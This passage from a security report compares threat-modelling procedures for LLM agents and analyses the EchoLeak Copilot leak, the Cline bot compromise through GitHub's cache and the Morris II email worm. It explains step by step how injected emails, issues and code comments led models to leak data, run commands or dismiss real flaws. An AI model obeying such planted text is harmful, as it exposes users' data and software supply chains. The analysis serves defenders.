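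ACaM then fills in each component's properties, first locking the answers that the component's own code settles, such as whether the news tool reads a secret. A language model then answers the questions that depend on meaning. It may answer that the news tool leaks nothing, because the tool sends the key to the news service only to log in. If an answer depends on another component, the model writes a condition. For example, the preferences tool leaks a secret only if the news tool has put one in the shared store.

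The last stage repeatedly passes confirmed facts between components until nothing changes. Here it confirms the condition, and the preferences tool's answer becomes "yes". The process has to end because settled answers never change. Any condition still open at that point becomes "unknown".

Ordinary code can now search the finished graph for nine kinds of pattern, each defined by a starting point, an end point and the properties required between them. The pattern for stolen secrets starts at a secret conduit, passes through components that may leak and ends outside the system, so it matches the key's route to the preferences server. Another pattern starts at a public conduit that a tool reads and ends at the language model, so it would find the route from the shop's delivery notes to the planner.

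The tracing stage handles loops poorly because it needs an order in which writers come before readers, and no such order exists if two components write to each other. ACaM leaves such components out of the schedule by default. Santra and colleagues found no such cycle in their test agents, but the shop's summariser and prompt builder could form one through the customer notes. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a separate analysis for loops that can repeat costly actions without an effective limit. But it would cover only half of the shop's out-of-office loop, since the other half runs through the customer's mail program.

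### How accurate ACaM is

Santra and colleagues collected 43 agents from public code on GitHub, averaging about six tools each. For the accuracy tests, they wrote out the correct core properties of 24 agents by hand. Ten were unmodified, and fourteen were copies in which they had hidden one or two routes for stealing a secret.

The first test scored the core properties with the F1 measure. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of a method's answers of one kind that are right, and R is the share of the right answers of that kind that it finds. The scores in the table are averages over the kinds of answer. The second test divided each planted route into seven facts, such as the secret, the order of the function calls and the exit. A method got one point for each correct fact and half a point for each partly correct one, and its score was the total divided by seven.

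| Method | Core properties, 24 agents | Planted routes, 14 agents |
|---|---|---|
| ACaM | 0.983 | 0.980 |
| ACaM without a language model | 0.934 | Not tested |
| Language model alone | 0.814 | 0.903 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.888 with Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Pysa, a code analyser | Not tested | 0.342 |
| Semgrep, a code analyser | Not tested | 0.265 |

The comparison favoured the language models, because Santra and colleagues tried several prompts and counted the best result for each agent. The models usually identified the secret and the exit correctly, but the order of calls they gave was wrong or incomplete 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. The two code analysers did badly because they do not account for a model that chooses tools.

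ACaM answered 99.2% of the core questions correctly. At that rate, one or two of the 190 answers for an agent with ten components would be wrong, and a wrong answer could be the one that matters. On one unmodified agent, ACaM's F1 was only 0.887. ACaM's developers also planted the routes and wrote the answer key, so it might score lower in an independent test.

ACaM reported 1,920 distinct paths in the 43 unmodified agents, about 45 per agent. Of these, 1,692 are routes for indirect prompt injection, which almost any agent that reads strangers' text will have. Santra and colleagues checked the 123 most serious paths by hand and found all of them in the code. They built working attacks for ten findings, and six of the attacks let an attacker run their own code on the machine. Six of the ten findings depended on the extra properties, which the accuracy test didn't cover.

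All ten attacks worked when the agents used a small model with little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused the blunt versions but complied with subtler ones. Santra and colleagues conclude that a stronger model can't remove such flaws. That clearly holds for two of the attacks, in which the agent runs hostile code from a tampered file before any model makes a decision. They didn't test a model stronger than Haiku 4.5 on the attacks that rely on fooling the model, and the newest models resist injection far better.

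The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each candidate path in a separate call and confirmed 99.4% of those rated high and 98.4% of those rated medium. ACaM uses the same model by default to fill in the properties, so these figures are weak evidence about false alarms. The most common false alarm was treating a developer's own file as something an outsider could write to. ACaM can also miss a secret if the program assembles the file's name while it runs. There is no complete list of the flaws in the 43 agents, so nobody knows how many ACaM missed.

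A full analysis took 57 seconds and cost 77 cents per agent on average. The version without a language model took five seconds and cost nothing. A development team could run the free version after every code change and the full one before each release.

### When a language model fills in the answers

A language model that fills in a whole checklist by itself is less reliable. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE classes. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling. Some outputs weren't valid answers. The eight included small models, so the newest large ones may do better.

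Invented components are a particular danger because an analyst may waste hours looking for one or, worse, assume that an invented safeguard exists. ACaM has several checks against this. If the language model makes up a conduit, the rule for it matches nothing in the code and has no effect. ACaM prompts the model to use only the component names it has received, and ordinary code checks that each condition has the right form. After every call to the model, ACaM recomputes the structural answers from the code, so the model can't overwrite them. The model can raise a conduit's label from "internal" to "secret" but can't lower it.

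These checks are less effective at catching omissions. If neither the fixed rules nor the model recognises an unusual channel, that channel never enters the graph. The model can also wrongly answer "no" to a question about meaning, and no fact from the code will contradict that answer.

An attacker who wrote the code under review may even cause such an error on purpose. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, found that false claims in a program's comments could make language models withdraw correct warnings about flaws. Withholding or filtering the comments helped much more than telling the models to distrust them, which helped little. The systems they attacked used fairly old or small models, but the danger is the same one the shop faces with its customers' emails, that a model may be misled by text a stranger wrote.

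ACaM is partly protected against hostile comments, because its model fills in the core properties using facts extracted by ordinary code, without the comments. But when the model assesses the finished paths, its input includes the source files word for word. A hostile comment could then cause it to dismiss a real path as a false alarm, even if every earlier stage had worked correctly. Santra and colleagues assume an attacker who hides behind a harmless description, and they exclude code written to defeat the analysis. It would be sensible to remove the comments before this last step and to have a person review the dismissed paths, starting with the most severe.

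The reviewing model may also have access to secrets that an attacker could steal. Microsoft (2026) warns that AI reviewers on GitHub read text written by strangers, and that the machines they run on may hold passwords for cloud services and for releasing software. Such a reviewer is an agent with untrusted input and sensitive access, so an analyst should ask the same five questions about it. A model that only fills in a checklist needs no tools or passwords, so the owner can run it on a machine that has neither.

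## Three attacks checked against the five questions

The bicycle shop is invented, so its agent has only the weaknesses its inventor thought of. Attacks on other people's systems are a harder test of the five questions, and three have enough public documentation to use here. EchoLeak extracted confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker published an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline. In a laboratory experiment called Morris II, a piece of text copied itself from one email assistant to the next.

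This exercise is much easier than real analysis because anyone who has read how an attack worked knows which arrow to draw. An analyst working beforehand would have to pick it out from dozens without a hint. To limit this advantage, "caught" in the tables below means that the question would have led an analyst to part of the attack using only what was public at the time. "Partly caught" means that the analyst would also have needed to draw something people commonly leave out, or to make a connection nobody had yet demonstrated. "Missed" means that the question would not have helped, which may simply be because it wasn't relevant to the attack. These verdicts are judgements, and because all three attacks worked, they don't show how many false alarms the same analysis would have raised.

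### EchoLeak: a stranger's email and a company's files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office programs. It answers an employee's questions using the emails and files the employee can open, including emails from outside the company. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how security researchers at Aim Labs exploited this to leak data.

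*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. A stranger sends an employee an email containing instructions to Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request. Later, the employee asks Copilot about a project, and the search retrieves the stranger's email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and writes an answer that includes an image's web address with confidential details from the prompt built into it. The employee's program loads the image automatically, and the request for it carries the details to the attacker. The employee never has to open the email or click on anything.

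The tainted source is the email, and the sensitive action is the disclosure that happens when the program loads the image. The attack crosses the boundary between text that anybody can send and files that only employees may read. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation". TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that the researchers at Aim Labs stressed that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

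Microsoft evidently knew about this route, because it had put three safeguards on it. A classifier looked for injections in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule allowed images only from a list of approved addresses. The email's harmless wording got it past the classifier, and the filter didn't recognise one way of writing a link. The approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other addresses on request, so the browser sent its request to that service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

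An analyst could easily have left that last step off the diagram, because the arrow from the browser to the Teams service stays among Microsoft's own systems and looks safe. To find the leak, someone had to ask where the Teams service sends its requests and draw an arrow from it to the whole internet.

EchoLeak was less novel than Reddy and Gujral suggest when they write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before it. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher told Microsoft in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He expects this kind of attack wherever a system combines private data, hostile text and a way to send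 data out. An analyst in early 2025 could have found all three in Copilot. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers.

Microsoft rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10, or critical, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the same score. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both assessments describe a leak that an attacker can cause over a network, without privileges or any action by the user. An analyst who records a severity score should therefore also record who assigned it.

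Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. The CVE entry appeared on 11 June, when customers no longer had to do anything. Before that date, an analyst who looked up Copilot in the CVE register would not have found the flaw.

A company that used Copilot would have been less likely than Microsoft to find the flaw. Like the shop's rented agent, Copilot is a single shape on the customer's diagram. Its answers go only to employees, so the diagram shows no arrow leaving the company and no disclosure to flag. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes Shadowleak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. The request to the attacker's address came from the provider's side, so it might not appear in the user's browser or the company's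 monitoring. The provider fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after it was reported. A customer can allow for such flaws by drawing an arrow to the internet from every rented AI service and removing it only when the vendor can explain what prevents that flow.

| Question | Result for EchoLeak | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What are the AI components? | Caught | The language model and the injection classifier are both easy to identify |
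| What type is each part? | Partly caught | The email is clearly retrieved content, but the analyst also has to treat the answer window as a part that can send data |
| What is known to go wrong? | Caught | Microsoft had fixed a similar leak in the same product in July 2024 |
| Which flows cross a privilege boundary? | Partly caught | The flow from the email to the answer is easy to find, but the arrow from the Teams service to the internet is not |
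| Where does output return as input? | Missed | The attack passed through the system once and needed no loop |

Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text and instructing the model never to obey it. David C's objection applies, since nothing in the model enforces the mark. Reddy and Gujral also propose access control based on where text came from, which ordinary code can enforce. Copilot could then refuse to open internal files while a stranger's email is in the prompt. This would annoy an employee who wants to compare a supplier's emailed offer with last year's contract, because that task needs both the email and an internal file.

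### Cline: a bot with few permissions and a shared cache

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of installations. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, where users report problems by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 the project added a bot, based on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new issue and respond to it. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) is the project's own account of what followed. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue, and the bot could run commands on the temporary machine that hosted it.

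The five questions lead straight to that flow. A stranger writes the issue, the model reads it, and the model has a tool that runs commands. An analyst would have flagged the flow within minutes but might well have rated it minor. The bot could read code that was already public and reply to issues, but it couldn't change the code. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, reports that the only secret directly within the bot's reach was the key that paid for its use of Claude. The worst outcome would therefore have seemed to be a large bill and some embarrassing replies.

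The serious danger came from a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that automated jobs don't have to download the same files each time. Any job in a project can write to the cache, even if the job's settings never mention it, which Khan calls "often misunderstood". Another of Cline's jobs built and published a test version of the tool every night, using some program files from the cache. Anyone who controlled the bot could put altered files there, and the nightly job would run them. That job had access to the tokens, which work like passwords, for publishing Cline.

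If the diagram omits the cache, the taint calculation marks only the issue, the bot and the bot's replies as tainted. Including the cache adds the cache itself, the nightly job, the published tool and the computers of everyone who installs an update. Reading the bot's settings wouldn't have revealed the bot's connection to the cache, because it exists by default.

The diagram could also mislead an analyst into treating the nightly job as less powerful than the job that published the finished product. The nightly job published only test versions, but its token could publish finished versions too. The marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool, ties it to the package. Cline told Khan that finished releases needed a maintainer's approval, but a thief with the token could publish directly without that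 approval.

Khan reported the vulnerability on 1 January 2026. He tried several times to reach the company and published his findings on 9 February, 39 days later. Cline removed the bot within half an hour and began replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous person told Khan that they had valid tokens. He passed this on to Cline, which answered that it had revoked all the old ones.

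On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish a version of the command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. That version stayed available for about eight hours, and grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* puts the downloads at about 4,000. The rest of the package was unchanged, and Rizwan found no sign of stolen user data. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Henrik Plate, an outside researcher at Endor Labs, also considered the impact low.

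Nobody has publicly proved that the thief got the token through the bot. grith, which sells security software, states as fact that the thief did. Khan found signs that someone tampered with the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, but he says only that the bot is the "most obvious path". Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the bot but does not document that the thief did. The route was open for 50 days whether or not the thief used it, and an analyst's job was to find it.

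The model's strength would have been a poor reason to leave it open. When Khan tried the attack on his own copy of the project, the bot ran his commands in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The model was Claude Opus 4.5. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, only 0.5% of attempts against that model succeeded. An analyst who had copied that figure into Cline's record would have badly underestimated the risk. Khan's text asked for what looked like a routine step in the bot's work, which may explain why the model complied.

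NCC Group's method would have raised the finding's severity, because the analyst replaces the bot with an attacker who can run commands. Rizwan reached the same view afterwards, writing that the setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". But the analyst must then work out what the attacker can reach, and only someone who knew about the cache could have done that correctly. That knowledge also had to be recent, because in November 2025 GitHub had changed how it clears caches, making them much easier to tamper with.

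The question about loops could also have led an analyst to the cache. The nightly job reused files that earlier jobs had saved, so an analyst who looked for output returning as input in the release process would have included the cache in their diagram and could then have asked who else writes to it. But the release process contained no trained model, so someone asked to review the new bot would probably not have examined that process.

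| Question | Result for Cline | Why |
|---|---|---|
| What are the AI components? | Caught | The bot was the new part, and its settings named the model |
| What type is each part? | Partly caught | The command tool is obvious, but the cache belongs to GitHub and is easy to leave out |
| What is known to go wrong? | Caught | Aikido Security had already published the same faulty setup, and cache tampering was a known technique |
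| Which flows cross a privilege boundary? | Partly caught | The flow from the issue to the bot stands out, but the one from the bot to the release process runs through the cache |
| Where does output return as input? | Partly caught | The loop is in the release process, outside the part that an AI review would normally cover |

Cline has since removed the bot, stopped its release jobs from using the cache, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with proofs tied to a particular job. Keeping the cache out of the release jobs would have blocked this route to the tokens even with the bot still running. The project now also tests whether old tokens have stopped working. No threat model would have prevented the February mistake, because the staff intended to revoke the right token and a management page listed it as revoked.

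A shared store also carried an unrecorded flow in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Morris II: text that copies itself between mailboxes

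A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) tests whether text can spread in a similar way among email assistants. The researchers named their experiment after the Morris worm of 1988, the first to spread across the internet, and ran it only in a laboratory, on an email program they had built themselves.

The assistant stores every email in a searchable database and retrieves the most relevant ones when it drafts a message. The text spreads in four steps:

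1. An attacker emails the first user, whose assistant stores the message.
2. The user later has the assistant draft an email, and the search retrieves the attacker's message along with others.
3. The model obeys the message. It copies the attacker's text into the draft and adds private details from the other emails.
4. The recipient's assistant stores the new email, and the process starts again there.

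A draft spreads the worm only if the search retrieves the hostile email and the model then copies it and leaks something. The chance of this is the chance of retrieval multiplied by the chance that the model then complies. In the first version of the study, from March 2024, the database held the hostile email and 50 of one researcher's own emails. In each round, one of those 50 was left out to serve as the message to answer. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini Pro.

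| Emails in the prompt | Search retrieves the hostile email | Model copies it and leaks data | Worm reaches a new assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10–20 emails |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2–5 emails |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 emails |

A longer prompt is more likely to contain the hostile email, but it also makes the model less likely to follow that email's instructions exactly. The worm therefore spread fastest at a medium prompt length. A designer might shorten the prompt to save money without realising that this also changes the risk.

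A later revision used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose correspondence became public. Cohen and colleagues found that, with 20 emails in the prompt, about one draft in five spread the worm when the assistant answered an email or expanded a user's text. The worm spread less often when the assistant wrote from a subject line alone, because the search had less text to match.

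The choice of embedding model also made a large difference. When the search returned 60% of the mailbox, it retrieved the worm 57.1% of the time with Google's embedding model and 34.7% with a rival of the same size. So the embedding model, which the shop's owner was likely to leave out of the inventory, can change how fast an attack spreads. The hostile email's opening mattered too. When the search returned 70%, it retrieved the worm 77.1% of the time if the email began with a paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% if it began with a general greeting.

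Cohen and colleagues then passed the worm along chains of 20 employees, assuming that the search retrieved it each time. Copying and leaking succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh employee, and 40% to 80% of the time by the twentieth, depending on prompt length. With a short prompt, the rate at the end of the chain was about 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models date from 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

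The model wrote the text of each email, but ordinary code decided who received it. This one boundary held throughout, so the private details went to the victim's correspondents and never to the attacker. The researchers concluded that this kind of leak would serve mainly to embarrass people.

An analyst who diagrammed one of these assistants would have found a loop, because the test mailboxes contained sent mail as well as received mail, and a draft could therefore become part of the prompt for the next one. That loop only repeats the text inside one person's mailbox. The text spreads through a second loop, which runs from one user's sent mail to another user's mailbox, and back when the second user replies. A diagram of a single assistant treats the other mailboxes as outside parties, so the analyst would have had to add an arrow from outgoing mail to incoming mail, just as the shop's owner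 had to connect two competitors' price lists.

The privilege boundary is also easy to put in the wrong place. The first hostile email comes from a stranger, but the second comes from a colleague whose assistant has already stored the text. A company that distrusted only outside mail would have treated the first email as untrusted but trusted every later copy.

| Question | Result for Morris II | Why |
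|---|---|---|
| What are the AI components? | Caught | The language model and the embedding model both come up when the analyst asks what produced each piece of data |
| What type is each part? | Caught | The stored mail is both retrieved content and memory |
| What is known to go wrong? | Partly caught | Earlier work on indirect injection had raised the possibility of such malware, but nobody had demonstrated a worm of this kind |
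| Which flows cross a privilege boundary? | Partly caught | A stranger's email is clearly untrusted, but a colleague's email containing the same text looks safe |
| Where does output return as input? | Partly caught | The loop through one mailbox is visible, but the loop through other people's mailboxes needs an extra arrow |

The loop depends on copying, so a defender can look for copying directly. The researchers' safeguard compares the model's inputs with its outputs and blocks drafts suspiciously similar to an input. It stopped every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. For someone who has the assistant write 40 emails a day, that would be about three false alarms per working week.

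*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) later repeated the attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and reported that it still worked. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version that appeared at a security conference, renamed the worm RAGworm and reported that each infected assistant infected 20 more within one to three days. If each of those infected 20 more at the same rate and nobody received the text twice, the third round would add 20^3 = 8,000 new infections within nine days. That is an upper limit, because colleagues mostly write to the same people. At the earlier rate of one draft in five, reaching 20 new assistants would also take 100 emails, which few people write in three days.

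Attacks now spread through files as well as email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration in which hostile text moved between coding assistants through the code repositories they worked on. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that used configuration files that an agent treats as its own instructions. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes text that spread through stored files from one agent framework to another, without any person taking part. An analyst would find the files used in each attack by listing every file an agent reads when it starts and checking whether any agent can write to it.

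The questions are less useful against the worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which uses a language model to break into computers and copy itself onto them. Its targets don't need to contain any AI, so a company could answer "none" to the first question and still be at risk.

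## What the procedures share and whether they find the threats

The five questions would have led an analyst to at least part of EchoLeak, the Cline attack and Morris II, but that judgement was made in hindsight. An analyst working before an attack usually follows one published procedure, and the published procedures have different starting points.

### The procedures side by side

| Procedure | Starts from | AI components and their types | Known weaknesses | Privilege boundaries | Loops | Output | Bought-in systems |
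|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2019 | Attacks on training data | No inventory | Eleven threats | Adds training data to the diagram | Asks whether users supply training data | Answers for a design review | Partly, through questions about suppliers |
| Berryville Institute, 2020 | Component | Nine components of any machine-learning system | 78 risks, sorted by component | No tracing of flows | One of the 78 risks | A list of risks | Poorly, since the vendor controls four of the nine components |
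| NCC Group, 2024 | The model's access | Every model, all treated alike | Assumes that the model is hostile | The main question | No separate step | Actions an attacker gains through the model | Yes |
| NVIDIA's autonomy levels | Flow | Tools, sensitive or not | Mainly prompt injection | Follows untrusted data to sensitive tools | Define level 3, but only within one request | A level and its controls | Only if the vendor explains how the system picks its steps |
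| Singapore's addendum, 2026 | Capability and workflow | Baseline components and three groups of capabilities | Risks of each capability | Taint from untrusted sources | No separate step | Controls and accepted risks | Yes, though tracing may be impractical |
| MAESTRO playbook | Layer | An inventory in seven layers | Threats in each layer, seven patterns between layers | Zones, with a check at each crossing | No general search | A full threat model | Yes, but promised controls count only as planned |
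| Intel, 2025 | Asset | Eight asset types | Attacks in a knowledge base | What an attacker can do to each asset | No separate step | Attacks in scope, with reasons | Yes, through written assumptions |
| ACaM, 2026 | Source code | Tools, helper code and models, with 19 properties each | Nine patterns of attack | Labels for secret, internal and public data | One stage leaves out parts that form a cycle | Possible attack paths | No |
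| Schneider, 2026 | Attack scenario | Five zones | OWASP's agentic list | Every hand-off between zones | From memory back to planning | Attack trees with controls | Only as far as the owner can see inside |

All nine procedures mention known weaknesses, and loops get the least attention. For a rented agent, NCC Group's method needs the least information from the vendor, because the owner decides what the agent may read and do and so already has that list.

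The procedures also disagree about what a component is. The shop's own inventory, for example, lists its customer notes as a part of the type "memory". Intel's researchers would count the text as an output when the summariser writes it and as an input when the prompt builder reads it. The MAESTRO playbook puts stored data in layer 2. ACaM treats a file that two functions share as a conduit, or channel between components. NCC Group's analyst replaces only models, so the notes are something a model has access to. Schneider divides even a single tool, placing its description with the inputs and its execution in another zone. A statement such as "we reviewed all fifteen components" therefore means little unless the analyst names the procedure, and two teams that used different procedures can't simply merge their records.

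A shared standard could settle some of this. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. AI security standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness. As a foundational project, the paper proposes a matrix of security objectives and components that a standards body could use to state which control applies where. The matrix starts with four objectives (redundancy, supervision, isolation, and identity with permissions) and five kinds of component (hardware, containers, networking, models and data), which gives 20 cells. Container isolation might apply to everyone, while redundant hardware may be practical only for critical infrastructure.

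Gekker and colleagues write that agreed AI security standards don't yet exist, and they offer the matrix as work for others to take up. The matrix currently has no column for tools, so the shop's refund tool would be hard to place. The paper discloses that three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and could gain from new standards. The idea is still sensible, because a buyer could ask two vendors to fill in the same cells and compare the answers.

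### How many threats people find

The most detailed figures on how completely people apply such a procedure come from conventional software. Over three years, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2013), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 final-year master's students using STRIDE. The main results cover the first two years, when 41 students worked in ten teams. Each team analysed all or part of a system for publishing digital newspapers, working from about 50 pages of documentation. The students had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish, and they used a published catalogue of threats arranged as trees.

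Two of the researchers then judged every threat the teams reported and counted the catalogue entries that applied to the system but were missing from a team's report.

| Threats | Average of ten teams | Team with the most correct | Team with the fewest correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.1 | 53 | 8 |
| Overlooked | 38.7 | 2 | 52 |
| Incorrect | 4.9 | 15 | 7 |

Across the ten teams, 81% of the reported threats were correct, but the teams found only 35% of the threats that applied. One exceptional team raised the 35% figure, and eight of the ten found 22 or fewer of about 60 threats.

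The students overlooked entries in a catalogue they had in front of them, so having a good list doesn't guarantee a complete analysis. The count leaves out any threat missing from the catalogue. It also gives every threat the same weight, so it can't show whether the overlooked ones mattered.

Teams spent an average of 25.1 person-hours, about half of them writing up their findings. They averaged 1.8 correct threats per hour of searching. Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the hours a team spent and the number of correct threats it found, though with ten teams they could have detected only a strong link. The catalogue also influenced which threats the students reported. They reported tampering, disclosure and denial of service most often, and these are the classes that STRIDE applies to the most elements and that have the longest lists of threats.

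Applying every entry to every element would have produced 214 threats for an average diagram. At the students' pace, one analyst would need up to 26 working days for the largest diagram, which had 26 elements. Counted the same way, the shop's diagram has 39 elements (15 parts and 24 arrows). The students avoided most of this work by analysing one element of each kind and letting it stand for the others, as Microsoft's method permits. That shortcut is dangerous for an agent because elements of the same kind can carry data from very different sources. All eight arrows into the shop's prompt builder carry data for the same prompt, but one carries the owner's instructions and another carries a stranger's email.

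Scandariato and colleagues call their work a descriptive study. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether STRIDE finds more threats than an unstructured discussion would. The students had more training than most of Microsoft's practitioners reportedly get, but far less experience.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared a group that went through a diagram element by element with one that went through it interaction by interaction. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024), the teams that looked at interactions did somewhat better, but the difference in productivity and precision was not significant. The experimenters didn't count overlooked threats, so the experiment doesn't show whether looking at interactions reveals threats that looking at elements misses.

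There is also little research on threat modelling outside the classroom. The Dutch cybersecurity centre notes that few studies examine where, how and how often developers do it, so the centre interviewed practitioners at large Dutch organisations (NCSC, 2025).

There is even less evidence for checklists written specifically for AI. ACaM's developers measured its accuracy on agents with planted flaws, and Pourhanifeh and colleagues tested how well language models sort threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE classes. Both tests measured software, so neither shows what a person using an AI checklist would find or overlook. Researchers could measure that by giving ACaM's fourteen altered agents to two groups of analysts, one with a checklist and one without, and counting the planted flaws each group finds.

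### Following hostile text through a research assistant

A checklist can show a route that hostile text might take, but not whether the text will still work when it reaches the end of that route. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI studied this using NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant. They published 10,796 recorded runs, about half on security attacks and half on harmful content. Both halves include runs with and without defences.

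A user uploads documents and asks the assistant for a report. The assistant writes search queries, searches the documents and the web, and summarises what it finds. It then searches again to refine the summary and formats the result as a report. The steps follow a set order and repeat a fixed number of times, so the assistant is at most level 2 on NVIDIA's scale.

Ghosh and colleagues introduced attacks in the user's request and in the text that the search tools return. For the search attacks, they wrote the hostile text directly into the results. If they had planted it in a document instead and seen no effect, they couldn't have told whether the search had failed to return the document or the model had received the text and been unaffected by it. They measured the effects in the first summary, the refined summary and the final report.

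Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* reports that the security tests covered 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each, and that the researchers ran every attack five times. That makes 2,310 runs and, with three measurements per run, 6,930 scores. Some risks weakened as the text passed through later steps, and others persisted. The article gives no example of a risk that grew.

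An automated judge helped produce the scores. It agreed with human labels in 76.8% of sampled outputs, so a small change in score between two stages may come from the judge. The attacks started inside the search results, so the scores don't measure how often a search would return a hostile document. In Morris II, that rate ranged from 5% to 100%.

Hostile text does not necessarily lose its effect over successive steps in other agents. The research assistant only writes a report at the end, so a later step has time to drop the attacker's text. It also doesn't choose tools, so an attack can't grow by making it choose more of them. The shop's planner, by contrast, can send an email or pay a refund at its second step, and no later step can recall the email.

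The method itself is easy to reuse. The shop's owner could put a test instruction in the output of the order lookup, where a delivery note would appear, and record whether it shows up in the planner's next tool call, in the reply and in the summariser's notes. This tests one flagged flow at a time, and even if the attack fails, the owner learns where it stopped.

Many other threats have had less testing. Baek and colleagues sort the threats to agents into 32 families. They closely examined 22 attack studies, which cover these families unevenly. Sixteen of the studies used a single agent, and only seven tested a defence.

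The studies also define success differently. In one, success means the model wrote a forbidden sentence, while in another it means an unauthorised action took place. Baek and colleagues would count separately an influenced answer, a redirected agent and a verified effect on the outside world. An analyst who records a success rate should note which of these it measures.

Results about how agents are arranged also depend on the attacker being studied. One study found that chains of agents were especially vulnerable to altered messages, while another found that chains leaked comparatively little private data. Both can be true because the attackers had different abilities and goals.

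### When every part passes its review

The main objection to reviewing a system part by part is that every part can pass while the whole is still unsafe. Schneider makes this argument in *Every Component Passed Review*, a talk at the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, using EchoLeak as his example. In his reconstruction, data leaves the company even though a reviewer approves all four components, finding that the mailbox is properly authenticated, the search filters what it fetches, only authorised users can reach the model, and the tools check permissions.

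In his article on threat modelling, Schneider explains why STRIDE tends to miss such attacks when analysts apply it to one part at a time. A hostile sentence can stay in a system's memory and affect a decision much later, and none of STRIDE's six classes describes that well. Each step of an attack may also be something the system is supposed to do, so there is no forged identity or altered program to find.

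Schneider gave the four ticks himself, and a stricter reviewer might have withheld some of them. His claim that what went wrong in EchoLeak "wasn't a bug" goes too far, because a careful test of Microsoft's link filter alone could have found the fault in it. EchoLeak needed both that fault and a bad combination of parts.

The theft of a stranger's address from the shop is a better example for his case, because neither the order lookup nor the reply tool had a defect. The owner wanted no customer's address to reach another customer, and that depends on both tools together, so nobody can establish it by examining either one alone.

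The problem extends beyond hostile text. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) shows that weaknesses in separate layers of an AI system, including its ordinary software and its hardware, can combine to make the whole system fail despite its protections. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) notes that research often examines those layers in isolation. The diagram of the shop's system omits hardware, so the shop's owner would have to rely on the hosting company to analyze that part.

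Checking combinations directly soon becomes too much work. Fifteen parts form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, and the address theft involves at least three parts if the planner counts as one. An analyst needs a way to choose which combinations to check.

### Starting from an attack

Schneider starts with an attack scenario and traces it through the system. He divides an agent into five zones, each with its own rule about what to trust.

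| Zone | How far to trust it | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Input surfaces | Not at all, including tool descriptions | Emails, delivery notes, help articles |
| Planning and reasoning | Not for instructions found in the text it reads | The planner |
| Tool execution | Only for the current task | Order lookup, reply tool, refund tool |
| Memory and state | Uncertain, since earlier users may have written it | Customer notes |
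| Communication between agents | No more than the worst input the other agent has read | The purchasing agent's messages |

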